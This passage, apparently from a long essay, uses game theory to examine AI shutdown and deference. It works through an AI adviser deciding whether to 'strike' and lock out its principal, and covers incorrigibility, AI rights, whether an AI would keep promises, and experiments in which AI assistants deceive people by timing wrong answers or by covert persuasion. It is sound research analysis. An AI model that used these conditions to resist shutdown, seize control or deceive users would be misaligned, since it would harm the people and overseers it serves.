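Giving the human more information does not always make the AI system defer more. Garber and colleagues show this with a second example, in which the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 with equal probability and the assistant has code of type A or type B.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

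Suppose the user can see only the first digit of the version number. The best plan is for the assistant to always ask. The user then agrees if the version is 2.0 and refuses otherwise, which gives an average payoff of 1.

Suppose she can see the whole number. If the assistant still always asked, the average would be 7/6. It does better if it runs code A without asking and asks only about code B, which she will now refuse only on version 1.0. The code then runs in every case except the one that would lose 5, for an average of 8/6. Her extra information makes this plan possible, and under it the assistant asks less often.

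Better but still limited communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct games in which the AI system goes from always asking to almost never asking when it has one more message to choose from. Both sides expect to do at least as well as before, since they can ignore the new message. But this assumes that the human correctly interprets the AI system's behaviour. If she ignores what its question implies, giving her more information can lower the payoff, and the AI system may then have a reason to keep her less informed.

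Not asking is harmless in these examples as long as the payoffs capture everything the human cares about, but Garber and colleagues point out that the payoffs may leave something out. They assume that there is only one decision and that asking doesn't lower the payoffs. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

### Asking when the human wouldn't listen

In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the AI system chooses whether to act or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The system asks because of rewards it has learned, not because it is uncertain about what the human wants. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds private information on both sides to a game of this form.

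Tong's example is a warehouse robot that is about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf is damaged. The operator can't see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30 percent. To her, the pick is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, so she expects

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

and would let the robot go ahead. Asking costs 100. The robot expects her to approve the pick even if it asks, so it doesn't ask, and the stack probably falls.

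The failure disappears if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator would then stop the pick as soon as the robot asked. The robot is uncertain how much she minds accidents, and assigns a 50 percent chance to her valuing the pick as above and wanting to stop it. Averaged over sound and damaged shelves, the rule is worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100), or 96 per pick. A purchasing adviser that requests approval for every order can't warn anyone this way, because its requests look the same whether or not it has found a problem.

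Without such a rule, the operator can still learn from accidents. On a damaged shelf, 90 percent of picks cause an accident that would never happen on a sound one, so she would learn quickly, but only through very harmful accidents. Part of the problem is that Tong's game, unlike the original off-switch game, doesn't let the robot cancel the pick itself.

### An adviser with interests of its own

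All of these results assume that the AI system is trying to serve the human. Suppose the purchasing adviser cares about the company's payoff but also receives a commission of c on every order that goes through. In the first example, acting is then worth 2 + c to the adviser. Waiting for a company that never errs is worth 6 + 0.6c, since the company approves 60 percent of orders. The adviser waits only if c is below 10, which is the amount the company loses on a bad order. If the company errs 10 percent of the time, the limit falls to about 7.

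If the adviser cares only about its commission, acting earns c and waiting earns at most 0.6c. Even complete uncertainty about what the company wants gives it no reason to wait, because its goal doesn't depend on the company's wishes. It might still leave the switch alone to protect its future fees, as in the repeated games, but that depends on what it could gain by acting now.

The difference in aims also explains why a veto is harmless here but usually harmful in Dessein's model of delegation. An adviser that shares the company's aims has no reason to distort its proposals when the company can reject them.

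Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make a system accept shutdown even if it has goals of its own. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes two methods besides uncertainty. A designer can adjust the system's rewards so that it is indifferent to shutdown, or build it to behave as if shutdown would never happen. Neither is easy to get right. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent their shutdown button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when doing so leaves them worse off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that maximising a single stream of rewards can't guarantee all the properties that researchers want from a system that accepts correction. It proposes separate objectives in a strict order, with safety ahead of the task.

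### Carey's objection

An adviser may also fail to defer because its designers made a mistake, even though they meant it to serve the company. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that the off-switch result gives little protection in this case. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework in which an AI system learns a human's goals while helping her.)

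In Carey's example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows the risky action's value and can tell the system what to do. But there is a 10 percent chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, so that the system assigns the risky action a value of either 2 or 54. A system with this error is still uncertain about the human's preferences, but it chooses the risky action anyway because both of those values are greater than 1.

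The error and the bad outcome coincide 5 percent of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the expected payoff. In every other case the payoff is at most 2, so the human's expected payoff is negative whatever instructions she gives. A shutdown command doesn't help if the system can decide whether to obey it, because the faulty system would calculate that it has no reason to.

If the designers hard-code the system to obey the shutdown command, the human can order the safe action and shut the system down if it starts on the risky one. The payoff is 1 in the 90 percent of cases without the error and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But if the system can avoid the situations in which the command works, the faulty version will do so, and the expected payoff is negative again. A large reward for shutting down would make the system shut down even when it is working properly. Compensating it for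 exactly what it would lose by shutting down works only if avoiding those situations leaves it worse off. If avoiding them brings even a tiny benefit, the faulty system will avoid them.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) makes the case for letting a system disobey. It shows that when people give imperfect orders, a system that correctly infers what they want can do better than one that always obeys. This result can reverse if the system's model of what people want is wrong. In the paper's simulations, a system missing some of the features people cared about disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a fully obedient one. A system with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than it needed to be but still did well. The paper therefore recommends erring toward a model that is too complex rather than too simple.

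They also propose a trial period in which the system obeys its first few orders and checks whether its own model would have led it to act the same way. If the ordered actions differ too often from the ones it would have chosen, it obeys from then on. A trial of ten orders improved the results of systems with missing features and did not worsen the results of the others.

Carey replies that the check can fail if the system's picture of the world is wrong as well. Suppose it can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, and always performs the bad one when it means to do either. It watches the human choose the good action, concludes that it predicted her perfectly, and performs the bad action from then on. If the good action is shutting down, the system passes its own check and then ignores every shutdown command.

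The two sides disagree less about what to do in practice. Milli and colleagues want systems to err on the side of obedience for now. Carey wants a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong, and thinks the same framework could describe such a system. For an emergency switch, Carey has the better argument, since a company needs the switch most when the adviser's model is wrong. The purchasing company could follow Carey's advice by keeping the power to block the adviser's account in its own ordering system, where the adviser can't change it.

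### What the switch is worth

If the switch works and the adviser is too weak to resist or retaliate, the switch raises the company's expected payoff in the first example from 2 to 6, because the company can recognise and stop every bad order. If the company fails to recognise a share m of the bad orders but still approves all the good ones, the gain falls to 4 × (1 − m).

A well-meaning adviser would try to keep m low by explaining what it knows. A disloyal one can raise m, because it writes the description on which the company bases its decision. If the adviser disguises three-quarters of the bad orders, the switch is worth 1 instead of 4. The switch also can't recover money the company spent before discovering the problem.

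The off switch is also worth less if the company comes to depend on the adviser. Suppose the company has dismissed its purchasing staff, so that switching off the adviser costs 5. Stopping a bad order then saves a net 5 instead of 10, so the value of the switch falls from 4 to 2, even if the company recognises every bad order. If switching off cost more than 10, the company would let the bad orders through.

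## Cooperation when one side could do lasting harm

An off switch protects the company only while the company can still use it. The other defences against a disloyal adviser are checking orders, cancelling the contract and withholding future business, and they also work only if the company can still respond after a betrayal.

That may stop being true as the adviser takes over more of the work. Suppose it manages the supplier accounts, holds the passwords and keeps the only up-to-date purchasing records. It could transfer the accounts to its owner and lock the company out. The company couldn't dismiss the adviser after that, because the company would have no other way to buy components.

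The prospect of future fees can keep even a disloyal adviser honest when a betrayal pays once and ends those fees. But if the betrayal removes the company's power to respond, the adviser keeps earning in every later round, probably more than before. Below, "strike" means an attempt at this second kind of betrayal.

### When a strike pays

Let R be what the adviser earns in each round by cooperating. A strike costs it c once and succeeds with probability q. After a success it earns W in every round, and after a failure it earns P. Earning x in every round from now on is worth x/(1 − δ), where δ is the adviser's discount factor. Cooperating is therefore worth R/(1 − δ), and striking is worth

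(qW + (1 − q)P)/(1 − δ) − c.

The adviser has no reason to strike if cooperating is worth at least as much. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives the condition

R ≥ qW + (1 − q)P − (1 − δ)c.

With R = 3, W = 5, P = 0 and c = 0, the condition becomes 3 ≥ 5q, so cooperation is stable only if q is at most 0.6. The discount factor drops out because a strike affects the adviser's income in every round by the same proportion, so the limit is 0.6 however patient the adviser is.

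If a strike involves a loss, patience is a disadvantage for the company. The table compares the limit on q with the stake limit from the ordinary repeated game, for an adviser that earns 3 per round.

| Discount factor | Largest one-off gain the adviser will pass up if the company can still respond | Highest safe q if a strike costs 5 | Highest safe q if a strike costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3 | Any | Any |
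| 0.80 | 12 | 0.80 | Any |
| 0.90 | 27 | 0.70 | Any |
| 0.99 | 297 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The adviser bears the loss from a strike once but enjoys the gains forever, so the more it cares about the future, the less the loss matters. Patience protects against ordinary betrayals, but a company that chose a patient adviser for that reason would make itself more vulnerable to a strike.

The limit on q also depends on what happens after a failed strike. If the adviser could still expect to earn 2 per round, perhaps because the company can't manage without it, the limit would fall from 0.6 to 1/3. If the company never noticed failed attempts, P would equal R and the adviser would lose nothing by trying. With c at zero, even a tiny chance of success would then be unsafe.

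The condition compares striking now with never striking. As in Bostrom's treacherous turn, an adviser whose chances are improving may gain more by waiting, even after q has passed the limit. The company therefore can't infer from a round without a strike that the condition holds.

### Why the company may act first

A company that foresees the danger has a reason to remove the adviser before q passes the limit. Suppose the company earns 4 per round with the adviser's help, 2 without it, and nothing after a successful strike. The adviser can't harm the company yet, but an upgrade next round will raise q to 0.8. Both sides have a discount factor of 0.9.

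If the company keeps the adviser, it earns 4 now and an average of 0.4 in each later round, for a total value of 7.6. Dismissing the adviser now is worth 20, so the company should do that. Both sides would do better with lasting cooperation, which is worth 40 to the company and 30 to the adviser, because the adviser gets nothing if dismissed. The adviser would promise never to strike. But once it has the upgrade, a strike will be worth 40 to it and cooperation only 30, so the company has no reason to believe the promise.

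If the company has to decide now, it should dismiss the adviser whenever it thinks the upgrade has more than about a 62 percent chance of causing such a rise in q. If the company can refuse the upgrade instead, that would be much better for both sides.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) uses it to explain preventive war. A declining state may attack a rising one because the rising state can't bind itself not to exploit its future strength. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) applies the argument to humans and increasingly capable AI systems. The paper mentions the First World War and the Peloponnesian War as possible historical cases.

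War wastes resources, so some settlement is usually better for both sides than fighting. In one of Salib and Goldstein's illustrations, a war would destroy 20 percent of everything the two sides are competing for, and each has an even chance of winning. Each side expects 40 percent from fighting, so both do better with any peaceful division that gives each more than 40 percent.

Now suppose one side's chance of winning will soon drop to 20 percent. The rising side could then expect 64 percent from a war and would accept no less in a settlement. That leaves the declining side at most 36 percent, less than the 40 percent it expects from fighting today. If its chance of winning dropped only to 40 percent, it could still get up to 52 percent peacefully and would have no reason to fight. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) identifies large, rapid shifts in power as the common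 cause of several kinds of war. The rising side could compensate the declining side in advance, but only if it already has enough to give.

Fear of preventive action can also provoke a strike. If the adviser expects the company to dismiss it next round, cooperating is worth only this round's payoff of 3. Striking is worth 50q, which is more than 3 once q exceeds 0.06, a tenth of the usual limit. A company that intends to dismiss a powerful adviser should therefore cut off its access before announcing the decision.

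### Changing the terms of the condition

Several changes can make a strike less attractive. The table starts from the example with a limit of 0.6, sets δ at 0.9 and changes one quantity at a time by one unit.

| Change | Possible remedy | Highest safe q |
|---|---|---|
| R rises from 3 to 4 | Higher fees, or a right to keep what it earns | 0.80 |
| W falls from 5 to 4 | Making whatever a strike would capture less useful | 0.75 |
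| P falls from 0 to −1 | A penalty for a failed strike | 0.67 |
| c rises from 0 to 1 | A deposit that the adviser loses by striking | 0.62 |

Restricting what the adviser can reach lowers q without changing this limit. If a strike requires control of the ordering system, the supplier accounts and the company's bank account, and the adviser has an 80 percent chance of taking over each, its chance of taking over all three is 0.8³, or about 51 percent. This assumes that the three takeovers are independent. If one stolen password opens all three, separating them does not lower q.

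The adviser acts on its own estimate of q, which may differ from the true value. Realistic tests can lower that estimate, because an apparent opportunity to take over the accounts might be a test.

Restrictions can also backfire by making the adviser's work less valuable. If they reduce q from 0.55 to 0.45 but also reduce the adviser's earnings from 3 to 2, the limit falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Because q now exceeds the limit, the adviser has a reason to strike that it didn't have before. The company would need to raise the fee or restrict the adviser further.

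Backups address the problem more directly, because they give the company a way to respond again. Suppose the company can always regain control after T rounds and then dismisses the adviser. With δ = 0.9, a successful strike is worth 50 × (1 − 0.9ᵀ), compared with 30 from cooperating. If the company needs no more than eight rounds to recover, even a strike that is certain to succeed is worth less than cooperating. With δ = 0.99, the limit rises to 91 rounds, so patience again strengthens deterrence, as in the ordinary repeated game. For the purchasing company, a copy of the supplier records and a few employees who know how to use it could offer better protection than any threat.

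### Letting AI systems own property and make contracts

Salib and Goldstein focus on R. They propose giving AI systems that can plan and act independently the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. They argue that this would make humans safer, and their argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems can suffer.

One model of this problem is a game between humanity and AI systems that have goals of their own. Each side can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently. If neither side attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

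Salib and Goldstein argue that current law pushes the two sides towards this outcome by treating AI systems as property. An owner has strong reason to replace a system whose goals differ from the owner's, and the system can't keep anything it earns. Threatening to punish the system does little more to deter it if it already expects its owner to delete it.

A right not to be deleted is a fragile remedy. In the paper's model, an AI system with this right gets 1,500 for obeying humans who exploit it and 1,000 for attacking them, so it does better by obeying, and the humans get 3,500. But this result depends on the exact payoffs. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to transfer at least 1,000 to keep the system obedient, which would leave them at most 2,999. They would do better to leave the system alone and get 3,000, but the system would then gain by attacking,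 so no transfer solves the problem. The right also brings humans only a loss, so an AI system would expect them to take it back.

A contract in which each side promises not to attack doesn't work either, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce smaller contracts, such as one in which an AI system designs a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each side gains 3 from every such trade, and either side can still attack at any time, which ends the trading. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a one-sided attack. The gains from trade therefore give both sides a reason to keep the peace.

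### How much the trading model proves

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades required. That is true only if the AI system is very patient. An endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. With one trade a day, the system would have to value a payoff a year away at no less than about 80 percent of the same payoff today. A less patient system would prefer to attack, no matter how many trades lay ahead.

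The model may also understate the payoff from attacking, because a player who attacks receives a fixed total that replaces everything it has earned so far. In a three-round version in the article's appendix, three trades bring 12 and a one-sided attack in any round brings 10. If the attacker kept the 8 it had earned from two trades, attacking in the last round would bring 18, and cooperation would break down. Salib and Goldstein do say that cooperation requires an open-ended number of rounds, with no known last round.

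A more important assumption is that the prize for victory is a fixed sum while the gains from trade keep growing. A victor that seized the world's computers could use them in every later round. The prize (W) would then recur in the stability condition just as the gains from trade (R) do, so adding more rounds wouldn't make peace more stable. Peace would depend on whether trade is worth more per round than a strike.

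Salib and Goldstein illustrate comparative advantage with a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. She should still pay an accountant $300 to do it, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI system that is short of computer chips might gain by paying people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better itself. It would lose that gain if it destroyed its trading partners, so W could be lower than R. But if it is short of energy, which people also need to live, it may do better without them.

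Comparative advantage explains why a victor might want people to go on working, but not why it would go on paying them once they could no longer refuse. If the victor could force people to work, W would include most of the value of their labour. So the case for rights still depends on people being able to resist, or at least on their labour being much more valuable when they offer it freely.

Even when trade is worth more than victory, both sides attacking remains an equilibrium, because a side that is attacked while trying to trade gets nothing. Whether an AI system should trade depends on how likely it thinks a human attack is. If the trades are worth 5,100 in total, it should trade only if it thinks the chance of attack is below 1/11. If they are worth 6,000, the threshold is 1/2, and at 10,000 it is 5/6. Cooperation becomes possible once trade is worth more than the 5,000 gained from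 victory, but the gains have to be much larger for trading to make sense when an attack seems fairly likely. Salib and Goldstein think the gains will be large, and that laws can help by making each side's intentions clear to the other.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general mechanism, but they come from groups of people with similar abilities, who couldn't copy themselves or replace each other's labour within a few years.

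Economic ties may also need to be very close before they prevent an attack. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft forum post that extends the model, compares two degrees of dependence. In the first, an AI system manages supply chains and electricity grids, while humans run the power plants and data centres. Peace is worth 3,500 to each side, but the AI system would get 4,000 from a one-sided attack, so it still attacks. In the second, the AI system depends on human labour to maintain and expand its hardware. Peace is worth 4,000 and a one-sided attack only 3,000, so neither side gains by attacking first.

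The numbers are illustrative, but they match the stability condition in that deeper dependence raises R and lowers W. The payoffs don't separate out q, which may also rise. An AI system that runs the supply chain is more useful to people and better placed to disrupt their lives. The purchasing company would be safest if it could still buy components without the adviser and the adviser depended on it for something.

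### Rights that make the holder stronger

Property rights could also raise q, the AI system's chance of success, since the system could spend its earnings on computing power, weapons or political influence. If a right to keep its earnings raised R from 3 to 4, the limit on q would rise from 0.6 to 0.8. But if those earnings also helped it raise q from 0.5 to 0.85, q would be above the new limit, and people would be in more danger than before.

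Salib and Goldstein would therefore combine rights with duties. AI systems could not invest in weapons, could improve their own capabilities only under human oversight, and would have to report to regulators how they use their computing power. Fines would depend on how much a violation helped the system gain power, even if the violation had not yet caused harm. For the same reason, Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI systems a right to privacy or a right to copy or improve themselves. These rules are meant to keep q down, and they can be enforced only because a system with property has something to lose.

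They also suggest emergency measures. An off switch that works only some of the time would still lower q. A mechanism that crippled the production of advanced AI chips after a takeover would lower W, and might do people only modest harm because most everyday computing uses other hardware. That threat depends on the AI system believing that the mechanism would work and that the AI couldn't disable it first.

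Salib and Goldstein conclude that rights are much more likely to reduce the risk of conflict than to increase it. They reason that conflict with a moderately powerful system is practically certain if it has no rights, so rights can at worst delay it. They accept that a delayed conflict could do more damage if the system had used the time to become too strong to resist. Their argument is also weaker if conflict is not practically certain, because giving money and legal protection to a system that had only a small chance of attacking without them could make an attack more likely.

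### Deals with one adviser

A company could offer its adviser a deal without waiting for the law to change. The simplest deal would be to pay the adviser a bonus for each round of cooperation. If q is 0.7, R has to be at least 3.5, so a bonus of 0.5 per round is enough. If q is 0.9, the bonus has to be 1.5. An adviser that was certain to succeed would require a total of 5 per round, as much as it could take by force.

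The company has to pay the adviser in each round, for as long as the danger lasts. A lump sum paid in advance has no effect on R, because the adviser keeps the money whether or not it strikes.

Alternatively, the adviser's owner could leave a deposit of 10 with a third party and lose it if the adviser strikes, which raises c. The limit on q then rises from 0.6 to 0.8 with δ = 0.9, but only to 0.62 with δ = 0.99. The deposit also has to be kept where a successful strike can't reach it.

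The company might also use a deal to learn about its weaknesses. Suppose the adviser is about to be replaced by a newer system and has a 20 percent chance of a successful strike. With δ = 0.9, the strike is worth 10 to the adviser, and cooperating for one last round is worth 3. The adviser would therefore do better to reveal how the strike would work if the company offered a reward worth more than 10 for doing so. The company could then repair the weakness, which would lower q for the replacement too. It should reward the adviser only for weaknesses it can confirm, since a loyal adviser could invent a plot to collect the reward.

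### Promises that humans can keep

All these deals require the adviser to trust the company. Suppose the adviser thinks that in each round there is a 10 percent chance that the company will end the deal and leave it with nothing. With δ = 0.9, cooperating is then worth about 15.8 instead of 30, and the limit on q falls from 0.6 to about 0.32. A company that breaks its promises to save money can therefore make a strike worthwhile for the adviser, even if nothing else changes.

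Salib and Goldstein suggest giving AI systems rights early, while the systems are still too weak to demand them. People could then take everything the systems produce, so giving up a share of the gains would be a credible signal that they intend to cooperate. Courts and written law would help, since an individual owner couldn't easily ignore them. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and non-citizens have secure contracts in countries where they can't vote, because a government that seized all their earnings would lose the benefits of trade.

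Rights that are hard to withdraw also carry a risk for humans. Salib and Goldstein reply that people would quickly unite to override those rights if AI systems did something frightening. This doesn't undermine the promise if people withdraw rights only after an attack, and the threat of losing them helps deter an attack by lowering P. But if people might also withdraw rights after a false alarm or a change of government, the threat lowers R as well. An AI system would have to judge whether people are more likely to withdraw rights only after an attack or for these other reasons too, and it might know little about how people would behave in a panic.

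### Would a stronger AI system keep a bargain?

The strongest case against relying on deals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, considers a young AI system that people could still shut down. People offer to let it become a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. In return, it promises to devote a large share of the universe's resources to a future that people would consider wonderful.

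Yudkowsky and Soares expect the system to break the promise, because nobody can punish it once it is a superintelligence. In the stability condition, q is then close to 1 and c is close to 0, so P hardly matters and the bargain is stable only if R is at least W. The bargain leaves the system with less than it could take, so it gains more by breaking the promise.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI system would keep a promise out of honour. They think evolution gave people a general dislike of cheating because that was easier to produce than an accurate sense of when cheating would benefit them, so people feel bound by promises even when nobody would find out if they broke them. Training an AI system is a different process and probably won't produce the same shortcut. People don't always keep their promises to weaker parties either, and they cite the treaties that European colonists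 broke with Native American peoples.

The system might still want to be able to bind itself. If a reckless competitor were two months from building a superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and the first system, the first system would benefit from a deal that people could trust. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that even if it could make a binding commitment, people couldn't distinguish that commitment from a lie or an honest mistake. If it offered them tools for inspecting its reasoning, they would have to trust the tools. They compare this with buying a used car for $8,000 that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The purchase makes sense only if the chance that it works is above 80 percent, and the seller's assurances don't help a buyer who can't tell good cars from bad.

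People's inability to tell the difference also removes the system's reason to be trustworthy. Suppose it promises a share s of what it will control. People release it with probability a if it is the kind that would keep the promise, and with probability b if it is the kind that would break it. Being the kind that keeps the promise is better for the system only if

a × (1 − s) > b.

If people decide by guessing, a and b are equal and the promise-breaker always does better. If s is one half, people have to be less than half as likely to release a promise-breaker as a promise-keeper. If s is only 1 percent, a slight ability to tell them apart is enough, which is one reason to ask for less. But a highly capable system could learn what people look for and imitate it, which would raise b towards a.

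Software that can inspect other software could solve this problem. MIRI researchers wrote a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. They proved that any two versions of FairBot cooperate, even if their code is completely different. Two superintelligences might be able to examine each other this way. People can't yet examine an AI system like this, and they would need to predict both how it reasons today and how the system it later becomes will reason.

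People who understood an AI system well enough to verify its promise might not need the bargain, because they could perhaps use that knowledge to build a system that was loyal in the first place. However, confirming one promise may be easier than designing a loyal system, just as checking a proof is usually easier than finding one. Nobody has shown how much easier it would be.

The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Salib and Goldstein accept that giving an AI system rights would achieve nothing if it could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself and had nothing to gain from trade. If Anyone Builds It accepts that weaker systems may keep deals, particularly if training has made them talk like honourable people and that talk still shapes what they do. It adds that a weaker system can't commit the stronger system it becomes to a deal, much as adults don't feel bound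 by promises they made at age four.

Salib and Goldstein disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about how long AI systems will remain in the range of power where deals work. Salib and Goldstein think an AI system would have to be extremely powerful before war served it better than peace, because a war would destroy resources it wanted and people might still do useful work. Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason for a superintelligence to devote many resources to people. On the narrow question of a promise that falls due only after one side has become unbeatable, Yudkowsky and Soares have the stronger argument, since comparative advantage gives the winner a reason to use people but not to honour an old agreement.

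Their argument is much weaker against exchanges that both sides complete while each can still respond to the other. A vaccine formula remains useful even if the system that supplied it later breaks every agreement. Similarly, an adviser that reveals a security flaw to the company for a reward can't take that information back. These exchanges don't bind the adviser later, but they can give people time and knowledge to keep q low. The purchasing company should treat each major upgrade as a new adviser, and estimate what that adviser could do with the company's accounts before giving it the old one's passwords.

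## Experiments with misleading advisers

The defences described so far depend on the agent judging its adviser reasonably well and acting on that judgement. Several recent experiments show how well people and language models do this when the adviser misleads them.

### Teams with a disloyal assistant

In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) gave 25 teams of three university students an AI assistant that began working against them partway through a 25-round trivia game. In each round, the players chose the question's difficulty and answered it individually. They then saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question and finally learned the correct answer.

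During the discussion, each player divided a set of influence points among the three players and the assistant. The team scored the points given to whoever was right. The points measure reliance because those given to anyone who was wrong added nothing to the team's score. Suppose a player gives the assistant 40 percent of her points and each person 20 percent. If only one person is right and the assistant is wrong, the team scores 20 percent of her points, compared with 33 percent if she had divided them equally among the people.

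For the first ten rounds, the assistant answered correctly 75 percent of the time. For the last fifteen, it timed its wrong answers to lower the team's score. It used a model that predicted how the players' trust would change, so it could weigh the damage from a wrong answer against the influence it would lose, the same trade-off that Sobel's enemy faces.

The researchers tried two versions of the assistant. One predicted trust with a formula from psychology, and the other learned to predict it from data on human players. The data-trained version significantly reduced scores compared with the first ten rounds. The formula-based version also reduced them, but with only 12 teams facing it, chance could explain the drop (p = 0.12). Papernotes' *Learning to Lie*, a third-party summary of a later version of the paper, reports the drops as 24 and 15 percent.

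The same teams played the honest rounds first and the hostile rounds second, so tiredness or harder questions could also have lowered their scores. These factors are less likely to explain why the data-trained assistant did significantly more damage than the other one.

Players responded to the data-trained assistant's wrong answers by steadily giving fewer points to the answers it supported. But they didn't learn to rely more on their best teammate or less on their worst. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that players began to distrust the assistant only after it had done significant harm.

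Even an ideal observer might have been slow to notice. Suppose a team starts with a 10 percent suspicion that the assistant has turned hostile, and that a hostile assistant would be right 50 percent of the time instead of 75 percent. Each wrong answer then doubles the odds of hostility, and each right answer cuts them by a third. After eight wrong answers and eight right ones, the odds have risen from 1:9 to about 10:9. The team now thinks hostility is more likely than not, but only after sixteen rounds, and the attack lasted fifteen.

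Unlike a purchasing company, these players learned the right answer after every round. The assistant needed that feedback too, and Musaffar and colleagues point out that real tasks often don't provide the accurate information about everyone's performance that their method requires. Slow feedback therefore protects a hostile adviser from discovery, but may also make it harder for the adviser to predict how much the company still trusts it.

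### Language models in the players' place

*Learning to Lie* tested language models one at a time, although its original title mentions teams of them. The researchers replayed the human games and asked each model to distribute the influence points. They gave it each player's record, the answers chosen and the team's chat, but not the question, which it might have been able to answer from its training.

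The models did about as well as people. DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher than the human teams over the 25 rounds, while GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 scored slightly lower. The hostile rounds significantly reduced the scores of all four. The two models that reason step by step before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, lost the most, mainly because they had done best in the honest rounds. All four are old, so these rankings are weak evidence about current models.

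GPT-4o mini did about as well with only the last three rounds of the record as with all of it, but did noticeably better when it could also read the chat. People's remarks apparently contained information about who was right that their past scores didn't.

The 2026 version of *Learning to Lie* adds that the psychological formula predicted trust nearly as well as the model trained on data. An adviser may therefore not need much data about its users to predict roughly when they will stop following its advice. *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026) considers using a language model to spot a hostile assistant in a human team.

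### Advice with a hidden sales aim

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* tested an adviser that tried to make a sale, unlike the trivia assistant, which tried to do harm. The participants were 2,012 frequent readers of e-books, who chose a book from a large catalogue using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly chosen a fifth of the books to be sponsored. Participants then decided whether to keep their book or take a dollar instead, and decided again after learning which books the chatbot or search page had promoted.

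| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books | Change in share keeping the book after the debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked sponsored books high | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
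| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 percent of the time. Replacing a search page with a chatbot did not by itself significantly change how often people picked sponsored books. The rate rose greatly only when the chatbot argued for particular books. The effects were similar across five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

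The accuracy figures are low mainly because most participants noticed no bias, and the researchers scored them as zero. Only 22 percent sensed any bias in the chatbot told to persuade. Of the books those participants named, 80 percent were ones the chatbot had promoted. An agent that becomes suspicious may therefore be able to work out what its adviser is promoting.

The share of participants who chose a promoted book was 55.5 percent with labels and 61.2 percent without them. The difference wasn't statistically significant, although the data are compatible with a real reduction of up to about 12 percentage points. In the cheap-talk model, an agent that knows its adviser's bias discounts the advice. Participants who saw the labels knew that the chatbot would promote some books and could see which ones, but more than half still chose one.

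Choosing a sponsored book wasn't necessarily a mistake. The sponsored books were a random sample of the catalogue, so they were no worse than the others on average, and the chatbot may have helped people find something to like about them. In each group, between 30 and 39 percent of participants preferred their book to a dollar, and the groups didn't differ significantly. The experiment therefore shows how far a chatbot can steer a choice but doesn't measure how much harm it can do. A company choosing between turbines could lose far more than these participants by following a paid recommendation.

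Compared with the neutral chatbot, a chatbot that persuaded openly raised the share of sponsored choices by 34 percentage points, while one that hid its aim raised it by only 14. In the repeated games, a disloyal adviser holds back because it risks losing future business. Here, an instruction to avoid notice had a similar effect. But labels barely reduced sales, so a seller that doesn't fear losing customers would have little reason to hide its aim.

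*Are You Sure?* (2026) studies a more hostile case, in which an attacker has taken control of an AI assistant and uses it to deceive its user. Only 8.6 percent of participants noticed, and in some scenarios experts in the subject were more susceptible than others. People who knew about the risk often didn't protect themselves. The study recommends warnings that interrupt the user's work and make checking easy, which a small label beside a product doesn't do.

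Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) argue in *When AI Persuades* that the fluent explanations accompanying a language model's answers give an attacker a separate way to influence how much people trust those answers. An attacker could then leave the adviser's recommendation unchanged and alter only its explanation.

### Stated trust and trust in behaviour

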